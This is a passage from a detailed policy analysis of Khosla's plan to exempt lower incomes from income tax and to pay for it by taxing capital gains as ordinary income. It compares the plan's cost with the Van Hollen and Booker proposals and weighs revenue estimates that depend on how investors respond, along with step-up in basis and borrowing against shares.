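The Treasury's table allows a rough estimate of the cost. People with incomes below $100,000 would still save $277 billion. There are 38.4 million returns above that level, and each might include about $75,000 more in deductions than it does now. If the extra deduction saved filers 15 cents on the dollar at incomes between $100,000 and $200,000, 24 cents between $200,000 and $500,000, and 35 cents above that, the government would lose another $537 billion. Two-thirds of the tax cut would go to people Khosla did not mean to exempt. The cost would be higher if each spouse could deduct $100,000.

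Congress could reduce the cost by making the first $100,000 tax-free and keeping the present rates on income above that. The single worker on $200,000 and a single worker on $1 million would then each save $13,170. But the people filing the 38.4 million returns above the threshold could all still get a tax cut.

### What similar plans would cost

In March 2026, two Democratic senators introduced or announced plans that resemble the phase-out and the deduction. Both plans have lower thresholds than Khosla's, and one would cost almost four times as much as the other.

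Senator Chris Van Hollen's Working Americans' Tax Cut Act would exempt single people with incomes up to $46,000, heads of household up to $64,400 and married couples up to $92,000. People with incomes above their exemption but below 175 percent of it ($80,500 for a single person) would pay either the normal tax or 25.5 percent of their income above the exemption, whichever was lower.

A single worker on $60,000 would pay 25.5 percent of $14,000, or $3,570, and save $1,450. The alternative tax rises faster with income than the normal one, so little of the saving remains at the cutoff. Novak calculates that someone on $80,000 would save $84 and someone on $81,000 would save nothing. The bill still has a cliff, but it is far smaller than the $13,170 cliff in Khosla's proposal.

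Van Hollen's bill avoids the larger cliff by raising marginal rates. The worker earning $60,000 now pays 12 cents in income tax on an additional dollar and would pay 25.5 cents under the bill. Khosla's threshold would require a much higher rate. If a single person had a $100,000 exemption and eligibility ended at $175,000, the alternative tax rate on income above the exemption would need to be about 41 percent to match the normal tax at the cutoff.

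*Working Americans' Tax Cut Act* (Novak, 2026) puts the cost of the exemption at $1.37 trillion over fiscal years 2026 to 2035. *Details and Analysis of the Van Hollen and Booker Tax Cut Plans*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Watson and York, puts it at $1.56 trillion. Watson and York also estimate that lower tax rates for many workers would encourage more work, which would recover about $200 billion of that cost.

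Van Hollen would pay for the exemption with a surtax of 5 to 12 percent on incomes above $1 million. Novak expects the surtax to raise $1.63 trillion, enough to leave the government $264 billion better off. Watson and York expect it to raise $1.48 trillion, which would leave the government $86 billion short.

Senator Cory Booker's Keep Your Pay Act would instead raise the standard deduction to $37,500 for single people, $56,250 for heads of household and $75,000 for couples. His office describes the first $75,000 of a couple's income as tax-free. The increase would apply at every income level, and about nine in ten households take the standard deduction, according to CBS News.

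The larger deduction alone would cost $5.1 trillion over ten years by Novak's estimate and $5.9 trillion by Watson and York's. Households between the 80th and 90th percentiles of income would gain an average of $7,165, compared with $6,265 for the top 0.1 percent and $445 for the second-lowest fifth. Novak also finds that the share of filers who itemize their deductions would fall from 13.3 percent to 2.3 percent. The 18.5 million filers who stopped itemizing would lose their tax incentive to give to charity or take on a mortgage. A $100,000 deduction would leave even fewer filers itemizing.

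Booker would also expand the child tax credit and the earned income credit for childless workers. In *The Keep Your Pay Act*, Novak (2026) estimates that the whole package would cost $6.4 trillion, or $5.0 trillion if Congress also raised the top two tax rates to 41 and 43 percent, as Booker has suggested. Watson and York's estimate with the higher rates is greater, at $6.7 trillion, largely because they expect the deduction and the child credit to cost more. Booker has also promised further taxes on corporations, but has not given enough detail for either estimate to include them.

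The Trump administration has considered a threshold higher than Khosla's. In March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CBS that the president's goal was "No tax, for anybody who makes less than $150,000 a year" (Smith, 2025, *Trump Mulls Eliminating Income Taxes for People Who Earn Less Than $150,000*). His remark did not specify how the tax would work above that income.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, estimated in *Ending Taxes Below $150,000 Would Lose $10 to $15 Trillion* that the government would lose about $10 trillion through 2035 if the tax returned gradually for incomes between $150,000 and $200,000. That is roughly $1 trillion a year, twice the Goodman Institute's $477 billion. The committee's estimate covers a decade in which incomes will grow, and it includes partial relief for people with incomes up to $200,000.

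| Plan | Design | Estimated cost through 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Hollen's exemption | $46,000 for a single person, with a capped tax up to $80,500 | $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion |
| Booker's deduction | $37,500 for a single person at any income | $5.1 trillion to $5.9 trillion |
| Booker's package with higher top rates | The deduction plus larger credits | $5.0 trillion to $6.7 trillion |
| No income tax below $150,000 | Phase-out up to $200,000 | About $10 trillion |

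No one appears to have published a ten-year estimate of Khosla's plan. At $277 billion to $340 billion a year, an exemption that ended entirely at $100,000 would cost roughly $3 trillion over a decade. That is about twice the cost of Van Hollen's exemption. It is well below the cost of Booker's deduction, which would be $431 billion in 2027 alone, even though Khosla's threshold is far higher than either of theirs.

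Lutnick's threshold would cost much more than Khosla's because households with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000 pay so much of the tax. They paid $398 billion in 2022, more than the filers of all 123 million lower-income returns combined.

### Refundable credits

Khosla has not said what would happen to refundable credits. If being "off the tax roll" meant no longer filing a return or claiming credits, the single parent on $22,000 would lose $6,127 a year.

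The June plan carries less of this risk, because Khosla describes the relief as a rebate of tax already paid. Congress could send the rebate without changing the credits, in which case the parent would neither gain nor lose.

If Congress instead exempted people from the tax but let them claim the credits in full, some families would gain more than the tax they pay now. The couple with two children and an income of $100,000 currently use $4,400 of child credits to reduce their bill to $3,240. An exemption would save them that $3,240, and they could also receive the refundable part of the credits, $3,400, in cash. They would gain $6,640 in total, about twice the tax they owe today. A $100,000 deduction would have the same effect under current credit rules.

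Some families who already owe nothing would also gain. A couple with two children and $50,000 in wages owes $1,780 before credits. Their child credits cancel that tax, and they receive the remaining $2,620, in addition to any earned income credit. If the exemption removed the tax, they would receive $3,400 in child credits, or $780 more.

These payments would add to the cost of the exemption. The Tax Foundation notes that the government classifies the refundable part of credits as spending, so the IRS leaves it out of its figures on who pays income tax. The $277 billion therefore covers only the tax families would stop paying, not any larger cheques they would receive.

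Exempting more income does very little for the poorest households. Novak finds that neither Van Hollen's exemption nor Booker's deduction would give anything to the lowest-income fifth. Booker's whole package would raise that group's income by an average of $1,840, or 21 percent, which Novak attributes mainly to the larger refundable credits.

### Payroll tax

Workers would still owe payroll tax under Khosla's plan. The single worker on $60,000 would save $5,020 in income tax but still pay $4,590 in payroll tax. The couple with two children on $100,000 would save $3,240 and still pay $7,650, and their employers would pay the same amount again. The Tax Policy Center points out that many working families with no income tax bill pay more in payroll tax than they receive in refundable credits.

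The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that ending the employee's share of payroll taxes as well would raise the revenue loss for the $150,000 threshold from about $10 trillion to $15 trillion. Congress would also have to find other money for Social Security and Medicare or cut benefits.

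## How much would taxing capital gains as ordinary income raise?

If investors kept selling as much as they do now, taxing gains and dividends at ordinary rates would raise roughly $250 billion to $290 billion a year. They would almost certainly sell less, but economists disagree about how much less. The Tax Foundation expects the change to raise $137 billion over a decade. If investors respond as weakly as some research suggests, the change could eventually raise more than $100 billion a year. Khosla's figure of $400 billion a year is higher than even the estimates that assume investors don't respond at all.

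### The static estimate

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which makes the official revenue estimates for Congress, puts the cost of the lower rates on long-term gains and qualified dividends at $252.3 billion for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) gives four other estimates for that year: $291.2 billion from the Budget Lab at Yale's model, $290.0 billion from the Policy Simulation Library's model, $199.3 billion from the Tax Policy Center, and $171.8 billion from the Treasury.

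Much of this spread comes from the data. Both open-source models project forward from a sample of 2015 tax returns, whereas the JCT can use recent confidential returns. Gains are especially hard to project from old returns. When the Congressional Research Service used the two models to estimate the ten-year cost of cutting the top gains rate from 20 to 18 percent, one gave $220 billion and the other $122 billion.

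The Congressional Research Service also used both models to estimate the revenue from taxing gains and dividends at the same rates as ordinary income, which is close to what Khosla proposes. The totals were $2.83 trillion and $2.77 trillion over the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Both are best read as static estimates, which don't account for investors selling less when the rate rises. The Yale model normally includes that response, but its revenue figures for 2026 and 2029 match its figures for the cost of the lower rates to the decimal, which suggests that this run left it out. The other model doesn't include it by default.

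The cost of the tax break for capital gains differs from the revenue Congress would collect by ending it, because a higher rate would strengthen lock-in, the incentive to delay selling assets or to hold them until death. Shareholders cannot postpone a dividend that the company has decided to pay.

### A formula for the response

Economists often describe the response of sales to the tax rate with this formula:

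R(t) = t × G × e^(−b(t − t₀))

R is the yearly revenue from the tax, t is the new rate, and t₀ is today's rate. G is the gains investors realise in a year at today's rate, and b measures how sharply realised gains fall as the rate rises. If b is 2, each additional percentage point of tax reduces realised gains by about 2 percent. If b is zero, investors don't respond and the formula gives the static estimate.

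A higher rate collects more from each sale but reduces the number of sales. To find where the two effects balance, take the slope of the formula:

dR/dt = G × e^(−b(t − t₀)) × (1 − bt)

Revenue rises with the tax rate t as long as bt is less than 1, so it peaks at t = 1/b. If b is 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 50 percent. If b is 3.5, it peaks at about 29 percent, and any increase beyond that reduces revenue.

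The product bt is the elasticity, the percentage fall in realised gains when the tax rate rises by 1 percent of its own level. Because the elasticity grows with the tax rate, a small rate increase can raise money where a large one would not.

Taxing capital gains as ordinary income would raise the top federal rate on long-term gains from 23.8 to 40.8 percent. Both figures include the 3.8 percent net investment income tax. If investors subject to the top rate realised $1 trillion of gains a year, they would pay $238 billion at the current rate.

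| b | Gains realised after the increase | Revenue at 40.8 percent | Change in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 billion | $408 billion | +$170 billion |
| 2 | $712 billion | $290 billion | +$52 billion |
| 3.5 | $552 billion | $225 billion | −$13 billion |

The increase breaks even when b is about 3.2. Several of the values that economists and government agencies use are close to that.

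### Behavioural estimates

The Tax Foundation estimates that taxing all long-term gains and qualified dividends at ordinary rates, for taxpayers at every income, would reduce deficits by $137.0 billion from 2027 through 2036, an average of about $14 billion a year. Revenue would fall in the first few years as investors put off selling assets, then rise above what current law would raise. After accounting for a slightly smaller economy, the Tax Foundation puts the ten-year total at $75.4 billion.

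These totals include dividends, and taxing dividends at a higher rate should raise money fairly reliably. Taxing only gains at the higher rate would therefore probably raise well under $137 billion, and could reduce revenue.

In *Raise the Top Tax Rate on Capital Gains and Dividends*, another Tax Foundation analysis, York and Watson estimate that raising only the top rate from 20 to 30 percent would bring in $362.5 billion over ten years. That is more than twice the yield of taxing gains at ordinary rates, even though the increase is smaller and fewer people would pay it. In the formula, a combined top rate of 33.8 percent raises more than one of 40.8 percent only if b is above about 2.7. The Tax Foundation's model does not necessarily use this formula, but its results follow the same pattern, with revenue peaking at a rate below the top rate on wages.

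The Congressional Budget Office's *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) includes a much smaller change, adding two percentage points to each of the three preferential rates. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimated that this would raise $103.3 billion over 2025 to 2034, starting at $2.4 billion in the first year and reaching $13.4 billion in the last. If taxpayers didn't change their behavior, two points on the $1.387 trillion of long-term gains projected for 2025 would raise about $28 billion a year. The JCT expected only $8.3 billion in 2026, the first full year, even though its estimate also includes dividends.

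Equal rates would add 17 points for top earners, but they would raise less than $878 billion over ten years, which is the two-point estimate multiplied by 8.5. Each additional point raises less than the one before it, and points beyond the revenue-maximizing rate reduce revenue.

The revenue also depends on whether step-up in basis is kept. *Revenue Effects of President Biden's Capital Gains Tax Increase*, Ricco's 2021 analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, examined a 39.6 percent rate on gains and dividends for households with incomes above $1 million, which would have brought their top rate to 43.4 percent with the net investment income tax. Ricco estimated that if step-up were kept, the government would lose $33 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2031, with nearly half of the loss in the first year.

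If the government instead taxed unrealised gains at death, the same rate increase would have raised $113 billion. Owners could no longer avoid the tax by holding an asset for life, so they would have less reason to put off selling. Ricco still expected avoidance, including a rush to sell before the higher rate began and a shift towards businesses that do not pay corporate tax.

The earlier Penn Wharton Budget Model analysis of Biden's 2020 campaign plan, which would also have ended step-up in basis, gave a similar result. It estimated that taxing gains and dividends at ordinary rates would raise $173 billion from 2021 to 2030.

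Ricco's figures do not measure Khosla's plan directly, because the plan would also reach people below $1 million. But most of the gains belong to the group Ricco studied. In the Tax Policy Center brief *Taxing Capital Gains of High-Income Taxpayers*, McClelland and Hunter (2024) calculate that a higher rate above $1 million would still apply to about 63 percent of long-term gains.

| Estimate | Change in the tax | Period | Total | Average per year |
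|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, two models, static | Ordinary rates for everyone | 2026–2035 | $2.77 trillion to $2.83 trillion | $277 billion to $283 billion |
| Tax Foundation, behavioural | Ordinary rates for everyone | 2027–2036 | $137 billion | $14 billion |
| York and Watson | Top rate of 30 percent | Ten years | $363 billion | $36 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | Two points on each rate | 2025–2034 | $103 billion | $10 billion |
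| Ricco, step-up kept | 39.6 percent above $1 million | 2022–2031 | −$33 billion | −$3 billion |
| Ricco, step-up ended | 39.6 percent above $1 million | 2022–2031 | $113 billion | $11 billion |

All the rows include dividends.

### Timing and the lesson of 1986

The closest precedent for Khosla's plan is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which taxed gains at the same top rate as wages. Congress passed it in the autumn, but the higher rate on gains didn't take effect until January 1987, so investors had time to sell first. Realised gains rose from $170.6 billion in 1985 to $324.4 billion in 1986, then fell to $144.2 billion in 1987. Research cited in the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 review of behavioural responses found that investors realised seven times as much in gains in December 1986 as in December 1985.

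McClelland and Hunter compare revenue in 1985 and 1987, before and after the top capital gains rate rose by 40 percent, from 20 to 28 percent. Revenue rose by only 26 percent. Most of that increase would have come anyway if earlier trends had continued, since revenue in 1987 was 8 percent above the trend.

Investors also sold early before the top rate rose from 15 to 23.8 percent in 2013, but the effect was smaller. Realised gains were 30 percent above the predicted level in 2012 and 13 percent below it in 2013. McClelland and Hunter suggest that the effect was smaller because owners had fewer gains left to realise after the financial crisis and because Congress settled the law only on 1 January 2013.

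Khosla wants a 2028 presidential candidate to run on taxing capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income, starting after the election. If that candidate won, investors would have at least a few weeks, and perhaps a year or more, to sell at the old rates. The Treasury would collect extra revenue early, then face a shortfall just as the plan's first payments came due.

Investors could also reduce the tax by spreading their gains over several years, because ordinary rates rise with income in seven steps. A single person with $1 million of long-term gains and no other income would owe about $350,400 at ordinary rates, including the net investment income tax, if they sold everything in one year. Selling a fifth of the holding each year for five years would reduce the total to $183,670 at 2026 rates. The investor would save about $167,000, nearly half of the new tax, without holding the shares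 until death or borrowing against them. The same strategy already saves more than $90,000 under present law.

### How large is b?

What happened in 1986 shows why b is hard to measure. Moving a sale from January to December changes when the government collects the tax, but may not change how much an investor sells over a lifetime. The revenue from a permanent rate increase depends on the lasting change in sales. Researchers who compare people's sales from year to year can easily mistake a change in timing for a lasting one, because investors also sell more in years when their own tax rate happens to be low.

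Elasticity estimates from the 1980s ranged from 0.3 to almost 4. Later estimates fall in a narrower range, but some still imply that a 17-point rate increase would raise money and others that it would not. The Congressional Research Service converts all the estimates to values of b so that they can be compared.

The JCT uses a value of 3.1 for b, and the Treasury uses 3.25. The JCT's value has changed little since a 1990 debate over cutting the gains tax. With b at 3.1, revenue peaks at a rate of 32 percent, and raising the top rate to 40.8 percent adds only $3 billion a year for each $1 trillion of gains. The Congressional Research Service expects that the JCT would have scored Biden's 39.6 percent rate as losing revenue if the plan had not also taxed gains at death.

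Some research that follows individual taxpayers supports values as high as the JCT's, or higher. A 2015 study by Tim Dowd, Robert McClelland and Athiphat Muthitacharoen implies a b of 4.8, after a correction. In 2024, Dowd and McClelland extended the work with more data and allowed for responses over a longer period, which lowered the estimate to 3.2. The Congressional Research Service argues that both studies count some changes in timing as lasting, because they use tax rates in adjacent years to tell temporary changes from lasting ones.

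Ole Agersnap and Owen Zidar instead used changes in state tax rates from 1980 to 2016, which are less likely to reflect one investor's unusual year. They also accounted for people moving between states, and found that the response to a tax change weakens over time. From their results, the Congressional Research Service infers a long-run b of 1.4, which would put the revenue peak at a tax rate of 71 percent.

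That 1.4 is based on the ninth and tenth years after a tax change. For years six to eight, the value is 3.05, almost the same as the JCT's, and the response is larger in the short run. Even if Agersnap and Zidar are right about the long run, taxing gains as ordinary income might raise very little during most of the first decade. A ten-year revenue estimate can therefore be low even if the tax would eventually raise a lot.

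Natasha Sarin, Lawrence Summers, Zidar and Eric Zwick argued in *Rethinking How We Score Capital Gains Tax Reform* (2021) that official estimators expect too little revenue. They said many studies focus on short-run responses and so miss the tax that investors pay later on postponed sales. They also thought the kinds of gains most sensitive to tax had become a smaller share of the total. By their rough calculation, taxing gains at ordinary rates could raise $1 trillion more over a decade than other estimates suggested. Zidar worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

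The Congressional Research Service also argues that, over the long run, investors cannot realise more gains than their assets produce. From 1987 to 2023, they realised about 61 percent of the gains that accrued. Selling every asset every year would raise realised gains by about two-thirds, the most possible. The 2015 study implies that abolishing taxes and selling costs would more than quadruple realised gains, an increase that could not be permanent.

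The Congressional Research Service derives a maximum b of 1.545 from this limit. It considers even that too high, because many people would keep a family business or a controlling stake whatever the tax rate. If investors would sell only 80 percent of their assets each year with no taxes or selling costs, b falls to 0.864.

| Source of b | b | Rate at which revenue peaks | Change in yearly revenue per $1 trillion of gains |
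|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 80 percent sold | 0.864 | None below 100% | +$114 billion |
| Agersnap and Zidar, long run | 1.4 | 71% | +$84 billion |
| Congressional Research Service, upper limit | 1.545 | 65% | +$76 billion |
| JCT | 3.1 | 32% | +$3 billion |
| Dowd and McClelland | 3.2 | 31% | −$1 billion |
| Dowd, McClelland and Muthitacharoen | 4.8 | 21% | −$58 billion |

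The last column applies the formula to an increase from 23.8 to 40.8 percent.

The limit is good evidence against the highest estimates. It is weaker evidence for an exact value of b, because it depends on the formula holding down to a tax rate of zero, where nobody has observed investors' behaviour.

The formula also may not hold for an increase this large, since those of 1986 and 2013 were 8 and 8.8 points, about half the size of the one Khosla proposes. With b at 3.1, the elasticity rises from 0.74 at today's top rate to 1.26 at 40.8 percent. If it stayed at 0.74, the increase would raise $36 billion per $1 trillion of gains, rather than $3 billion. Both versions fit investors' behaviour at today's rate equally well.

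The choice of b matters less for a five-point increase, from 20 to 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this increase would have raised $69.4 billion in 2025 if taxpayers did not respond, $45.9 billion with Agersnap and Zidar's b, and $19.6 billion with the JCT's. Only the 2015 study's b produces a loss, of $4.6 billion. The evidence that a modest increase would raise money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fully equal rates would.

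The Congressional Research Service concludes that the elasticity is probably below 0.5 at a tax rate of 22 percent, which means a b below about 2.3. Its criticism of the older studies is persuasive, and equal rates would probably raise a meaningful sum in the long run. But Congress relies on the JCT's estimates. Unless the JCT lowers its b, legislators who wanted to use equal rates to pay for a tax cut would be credited with very little revenue.

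### Khosla's $400 billion a year

Khosla's estimate is about $110 billion above the highest static estimate for 2026. His plan would start after 2028, when investors may have more gains to realise. But the estimates from the two open-source models are both about $260 billion for 2029, when the plan might begin, and the higher of the two reaches only $316 billion by 2035, the last year they cover.

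Those figures include dividends, which Khosla does not mention when he explains the $400 billion. The static figure for gains alone is smaller. A 17-point rate increase on the $1.387 trillion in gains projected for 2025 would raise $236 billion, and even that is too high because investors below the top bracket would face a smaller increase.

A 17-point increase would raise $400 billion a year only if investors realised about $2.35 trillion of gains a year, all taxed at the top rate, and sold as much as before. With Agersnap and Zidar's long-run b, realised gains before the increase would have to be about $4.8 trillion a year, more than three times the 2025 projection.

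If the last table is applied to $1.387 trillion of gains, the long-run revenue would be roughly $116 billion a year with Agersnap and Zidar's b, $159 billion with the lowest b in the table, and $4 billion with the JCT's. Including dividends would raise these estimates, and accounting for the smaller tax increase on investors below the top bracket would lower them.

Refunding income tax to everyone under $75,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, and Khosla would pay displaced workers first. By the Tax Foundation's estimate, ten years of revenue from taxing capital gains as ordinary income would not cover one year of the refunds. With the lowest value of b in the table, annual revenue would roughly cover the refunds but leave almost nothing for displaced workers. His March plan would exempt everyone below $100,000, at a cost of $277 billion to $340 billion a year, and it comes close to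 balancing only on the higher static estimates.

Khosla may have assumed that gains will grow very quickly, or counted money from closing other tax breaks. He may also have confused the total tax on gains with the increase in that tax. A rate of 40.8 percent on $1 trillion of gains would collect $408 billion, but investors already pay $238 billion of that.

### Do people with incomes above $10 million pay 40 percent?

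Khosla often cites a figure of 40 percent to support the plan, but he has used it for two different things. In his February post on X, quoted by City AM, he said that people with incomes above $10 million a year paid 40 percent of capital gains taxes. In the June op-ed, which Kritik Bakis reposted, he said that this group accounted for about 40 percent of the gains themselves. He mixed the two in his March interview with Fortune, where he described "40% of all capital gains" as being "paid" by these people.

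The June version is accurate, at least for 2021. McClelland and Hunter report that people with adjusted gross incomes above $10 million realised more than 42 percent of long-term gains that year. All people with incomes above $1 million together realised nearly 70 percent, or $1.3 trillion.

The top group's share of the tax should be higher than its share of the gains, because many other investors pay 15 percent or nothing. If the top group pays 23.8 percent on its gains and the average for all investors is 20 to 21 percent, as government and Tax Policy Center estimates suggest, the top group pays nearly half of the tax. So Khosla's February claim was probably too low. But 2021 was an unusually strong year for gains, and the top group's share may be different in other years.

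Because of this concentration, most of the new tax would fall on very rich people, as Khosla intends, and the revenue would depend on how a small number of people behave. They can afford good tax advice and do not usually need to sell assets in any particular year, so they might respond more than others to a higher rate.

The research does not support this. McClelland and Hunter cite a study that found people with million-dollar incomes year after year are no more responsive than investors with lower incomes. An older study by Alan Auerbach and Jonathan Siegel found almost no lasting response among very wealthy investors, although its results varied considerably with the method.

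Many people with large gains have high taxable incomes for only a few years. Of the taxpayers who had more than $1 million of taxable income in some year between 2012 and 2021, about two-thirds passed that level in three years or fewer. Some had sold a business or an expensive home. These sellers often benefit most from spreading a sale over several years, although a contract or a business partner may prevent it.

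### Would an AI stock boom change the estimate?

Capital gains rise and fall much more than wages. McClelland and Hunter's figures imply that investors realised almost $1.9 trillion of long-term gains in 2021. The Congressional Research Service used a projection for 2025, made at the start of that year, that was about a quarter lower. In a year like 2021, a 17-point rate increase would raise about $320 billion if nobody changed their behaviour in response, which is still less than Khosla expects.

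Investors may soon have far more gains to realise. Rohatyn (2026), in *Rich Americans should welcome higher capital-gains taxes*, wrote in June that several well-known private companies were expected to go public that year at combined valuations in the trillions of dollars. SpaceX's offering alone could raise up to $80 billion, which would make it the largest ever.

A high valuation does not produce tax revenue by itself. When a company issues new shares, the buyers' money goes to the company, not to its founders and early investors. Those who want to keep control may never sell their shares. An AI boom could therefore create trillions of dollars in unrealised gains but add much less to taxable gains.

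Suppose the boom did lead investors to realise another $1 trillion every year, on top of the $1.387 trillion. If investors did not respond to the higher rate, a 17-point increase would then raise $406 billion, close to Khosla's figure. With Agersnap and Zidar's long-run b, it would raise about $200 billion. Under present law, the government would already collect up to $238 billion a year from the extra gains, so it would receive much of the revenue from an AI boom without changing tax rates.

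In the formula, a boom in capital gains makes the revenue effect of a rate increase larger but does not turn a revenue loss into a revenue increase. If b is above 3.2, doubling the amount of capital gains doubles the revenue loss.

If AI companies' shares fell sharply, investors would have fewer gains to realise and more losses to subtract, and revenue could drop for several years. Khosla would use this money for yearly payments to people who had lost work. A market crash that led to layoffs would reduce the revenue just as more people needed the payments, and the government would have to borrow, cut the payments or draw on a reserve built up in good years.

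## Would ending other tax breaks make the plan revenue-neutral?

Ending the tax breaks that Khosla targets would probably raise $10 billion to $40 billion a year in total. That would not pay for the March plan unless investors hardly reacted to a higher rate on capital gains. The June plan would pay out only what it collected, but if revenue matched a middle estimate, it could not refund everyone earning under $75,000 and still have money for displaced workers. Khosla has left out a larger reform, ending step-up in basis, which could raise $20 billion a year or more.

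### Loss carryforwards

People who lose money in a market crash, or when a company they founded or backed fails, can carry those losses forward and set them against gains they make years later.

Some investors also create losses on purpose. They buy many stocks, sell the ones that fall, and use the losses to cancel other gains (Levine 2026, *Tax Alpha Needs Some Real Alpha*). Suppose half of an investor's shares rise by $1 million and the other half fall by $1 million. By selling only the losers, the investor gets a $1 million deduction without losing any money overall. If the investor keeps the winners until death, nobody pays income tax on the $1 million gain.

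Ending carryforwards would stop some of this, but it would also tax people who had made no profit. Suppose one investor loses $1 million in December and makes $1 million the following January, while another does both in January. Neither is any richer, but if Congress taxed gains as ordinary income and ended carryforwards, the first would owe about $350,400 at 2026 rates and the second would owe nothing.

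Investors with large portfolios could often avoid the problem by selling profitable and losing investments in the same year, but someone with a single failed business could not. Venture capital funds would also be worse off, because their failures usually come years before their successes.

The change would discourage risky investments in general. For example, an investor might have an even chance of gaining or losing $1 million. If the government takes 40.8 percent of the gain and allows no deduction for the loss, the investor either keeps $592,000 or loses the full $1 million, an average loss of $204,000. If the investor can deduct the loss in full, the average is zero. It would be sounder for Congress to disallow the deduction only when the investor still holds unrealised gains of the same size as the loss.

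There seems to be no published estimate of how much ending carryforwards would raise. If $50 billion of losses from earlier years now offset gains each year, disallowing them would raise at most about $20 billion a year at the new top rate, and less once investors began selling losing assets in the same year as profitable ones.

### Master limited partnerships

Congress generally taxes a partnership as a corporation if its units trade on an exchange. Master limited partnerships avoid this because they get at least 90 percent of their income from approved sources, mainly natural resources and the pipelines that carry them. Their investors instead report a share of the profit on their own tax returns.

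The investors can also put off much of their tax. Depreciation on pipelines and other equipment offsets most of the profit, so the tax agency treats much of each cash payment as a return of the investor's own money. Someone who buys a unit for $100 and receives $60 in such payments has a basis of $40 left. If they sell the unit for $100, they have a taxable gain of $60, part of which current law already taxes at ordinary rates. If they die before selling, their heir's basis is $100 and the $60 goes untaxed.

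To end the exception, Congress would tax these partnerships as corporations, at 21 percent of profit, and treat most of their payments to investors as dividends. A reasonable guess is that this would raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year from the whole industry, after allowing for depreciation. Raising $10 billion a year would take about $48 billion of taxable profit, and Enterprise Products and Energy Transfer, two of the largest partnerships, each earn roughly $5 billion to $6 billion.

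### Borrowing against unrealised gains

Some very rich people borrow large sums against their shares. A 2021 Forbes analysis of the 400 richest Americans, cited in Tax Notes, found that about 20 percent of those whose wealth was mainly in listed companies had pledged substantial amounts of stock, worth $185 billion in all. Larry Ellison of Oracle had pledged more than $30 billion of stock by August 2023. These figures are the value of the collateral, and the loans are normally smaller.

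For most rich people, borrowing matters much less than holding on to assets that have risen in value. In *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, the law professors Fox and Liscow used two decades of household data to show that borrowing by the wealthiest 1 percent came to 1 to 2 percent of their economic income, which includes unrealised gains. Those gains were 20 to 40 times their borrowing. Most of them live on salaries, dividends and business profits, and save the rest while their assets grow untaxed.

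Khosla did not say how he would end tax-free borrowing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the investor Dave Friedberg had suggested charging capital gains tax when an owner borrows against an untaxed gain. On 2 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines, the *Redistribution Of Billions by Instituting New High-income Obligations on Overlooked Debt Act* (2026), or ROBINHOOD Act. It would treat a loan as a sale and tax the borrower on a gain equal to the loan. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the bill covers only people with incomes above $100 million or assets above $1 billion.

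An earlier House bill of the same name, from Representative Dan Goldman, instead proposed a flat 20 percent tax on loans backed by capital assets for individuals with incomes above $400,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Levi’s Heir in Congress Pushes End to Tax Loophole for Ultrarich*. The bill exempted home mortgages.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports a tax on such loans, lists two sets of revenue estimates. The Bipartisan Policy Center and the Tax Foundation expect an 8 percent tax to raise $100 billion, and the Budget Lab at Yale expects $102 billion to $147 billion, depending on which loans count. Such estimates normally cover ten years. If these do, the tax would raise about $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

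Goldman gives a much higher figure, writing in Citizens Union's *Restoring Fiscal Fairness* that his bill would raise more than $30 billion a year. At a 20 percent tax rate, that would require more than $150 billion of taxable loans every year, even though the tax would give people a strong reason to borrow less.

The National Taxpayers Union opposes any tax on loans. It argues that people borrow against assets for many good reasons and must eventually repay the loans. It believes the real problem is how the tax code treats assets at death.

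### A founder with $100 million of stock

The example below shows how much the tax rules at death matter. A founder owns shares worth $100 million that cost almost nothing, borrows $20 million against them over several years, spends the money, and dies still holding the shares. For simplicity, the share price stays the same, the loan carries no interest, and all gains are taxed at the top rate.

Under present law, the founder owes no income tax on the loan. At death, the basis of the shares resets to $100 million. The estate sells $20 million of shares to repay the bank and has no taxable gain. The heirs receive the other $80 million and could sell those shares the next day without owing income tax. The estate owes about $26 million in estate tax, but it would owe the same on any $80 million fortune, even if someone had already paid income tax on it.

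Taxing gains as ordinary income would not change this result, and it would make borrowing, which avoids the tax entirely, more attractive. At today's 23.8 percent rate, the founder would have to sell $26.2 million of shares and pay $6.2 million in tax to have $20 million left to spend. At 40.8 percent, the founder would have to sell $33.8 million and pay $13.8 million.

The next table adds other reforms to the 40.8 percent rate.

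| Reform added to equal rates | Tax when the founder borrows | Tax at death | Tax when the estate or heirs sell | Gain that escapes income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| A loan counts as a sale | $8.2 million | $0 | $0 | $80 million |
| Heirs keep the founder's basis | $0 | $0 | $40.8 million | None, once they sell everything |
| Death counts as a sale | $0 | $40.8 million | $0 | None |

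A tax on the loan would apply only to the $20 million that the founder borrowed, and neither bill would necessarily tax even that. Gallego's bill covers only people far richer than this founder, and Goldman's would not apply if the founder lived on loans and reported an income below $400,000.

If the heirs kept the founder's basis, a system called carryover basis, the estate would owe $13.8 million when it sold shares to repay the bank. The remaining $27 million would come due only as the heirs sold their shares, and they could delay that by borrowing too.

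If death counted as a sale, the government would collect the full $40.8 million straight away. But if the estate could deduct that bill before working out its estate tax, the estate tax would fall from $26 million to about $9.7 million, so the government would gain only about $24.5 million overall.

### Would Khosla end step-up in basis?

Khosla does not appear to have proposed ending step-up. He mentioned loans in February but not inheritance, and he didn't raise step-up in the March interview or the June op-ed. He may have had other breaks in mind, since he introduced his February list with the word "like" in the post that TechSpot reproduced. He also told Fortune that "All income is ordinary income", in remarks that Gioino reported. But step-up removes inherited gains from the heir's income altogether rather than lowering the rate on them, so a rule that taxed all income alike would still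 miss them.

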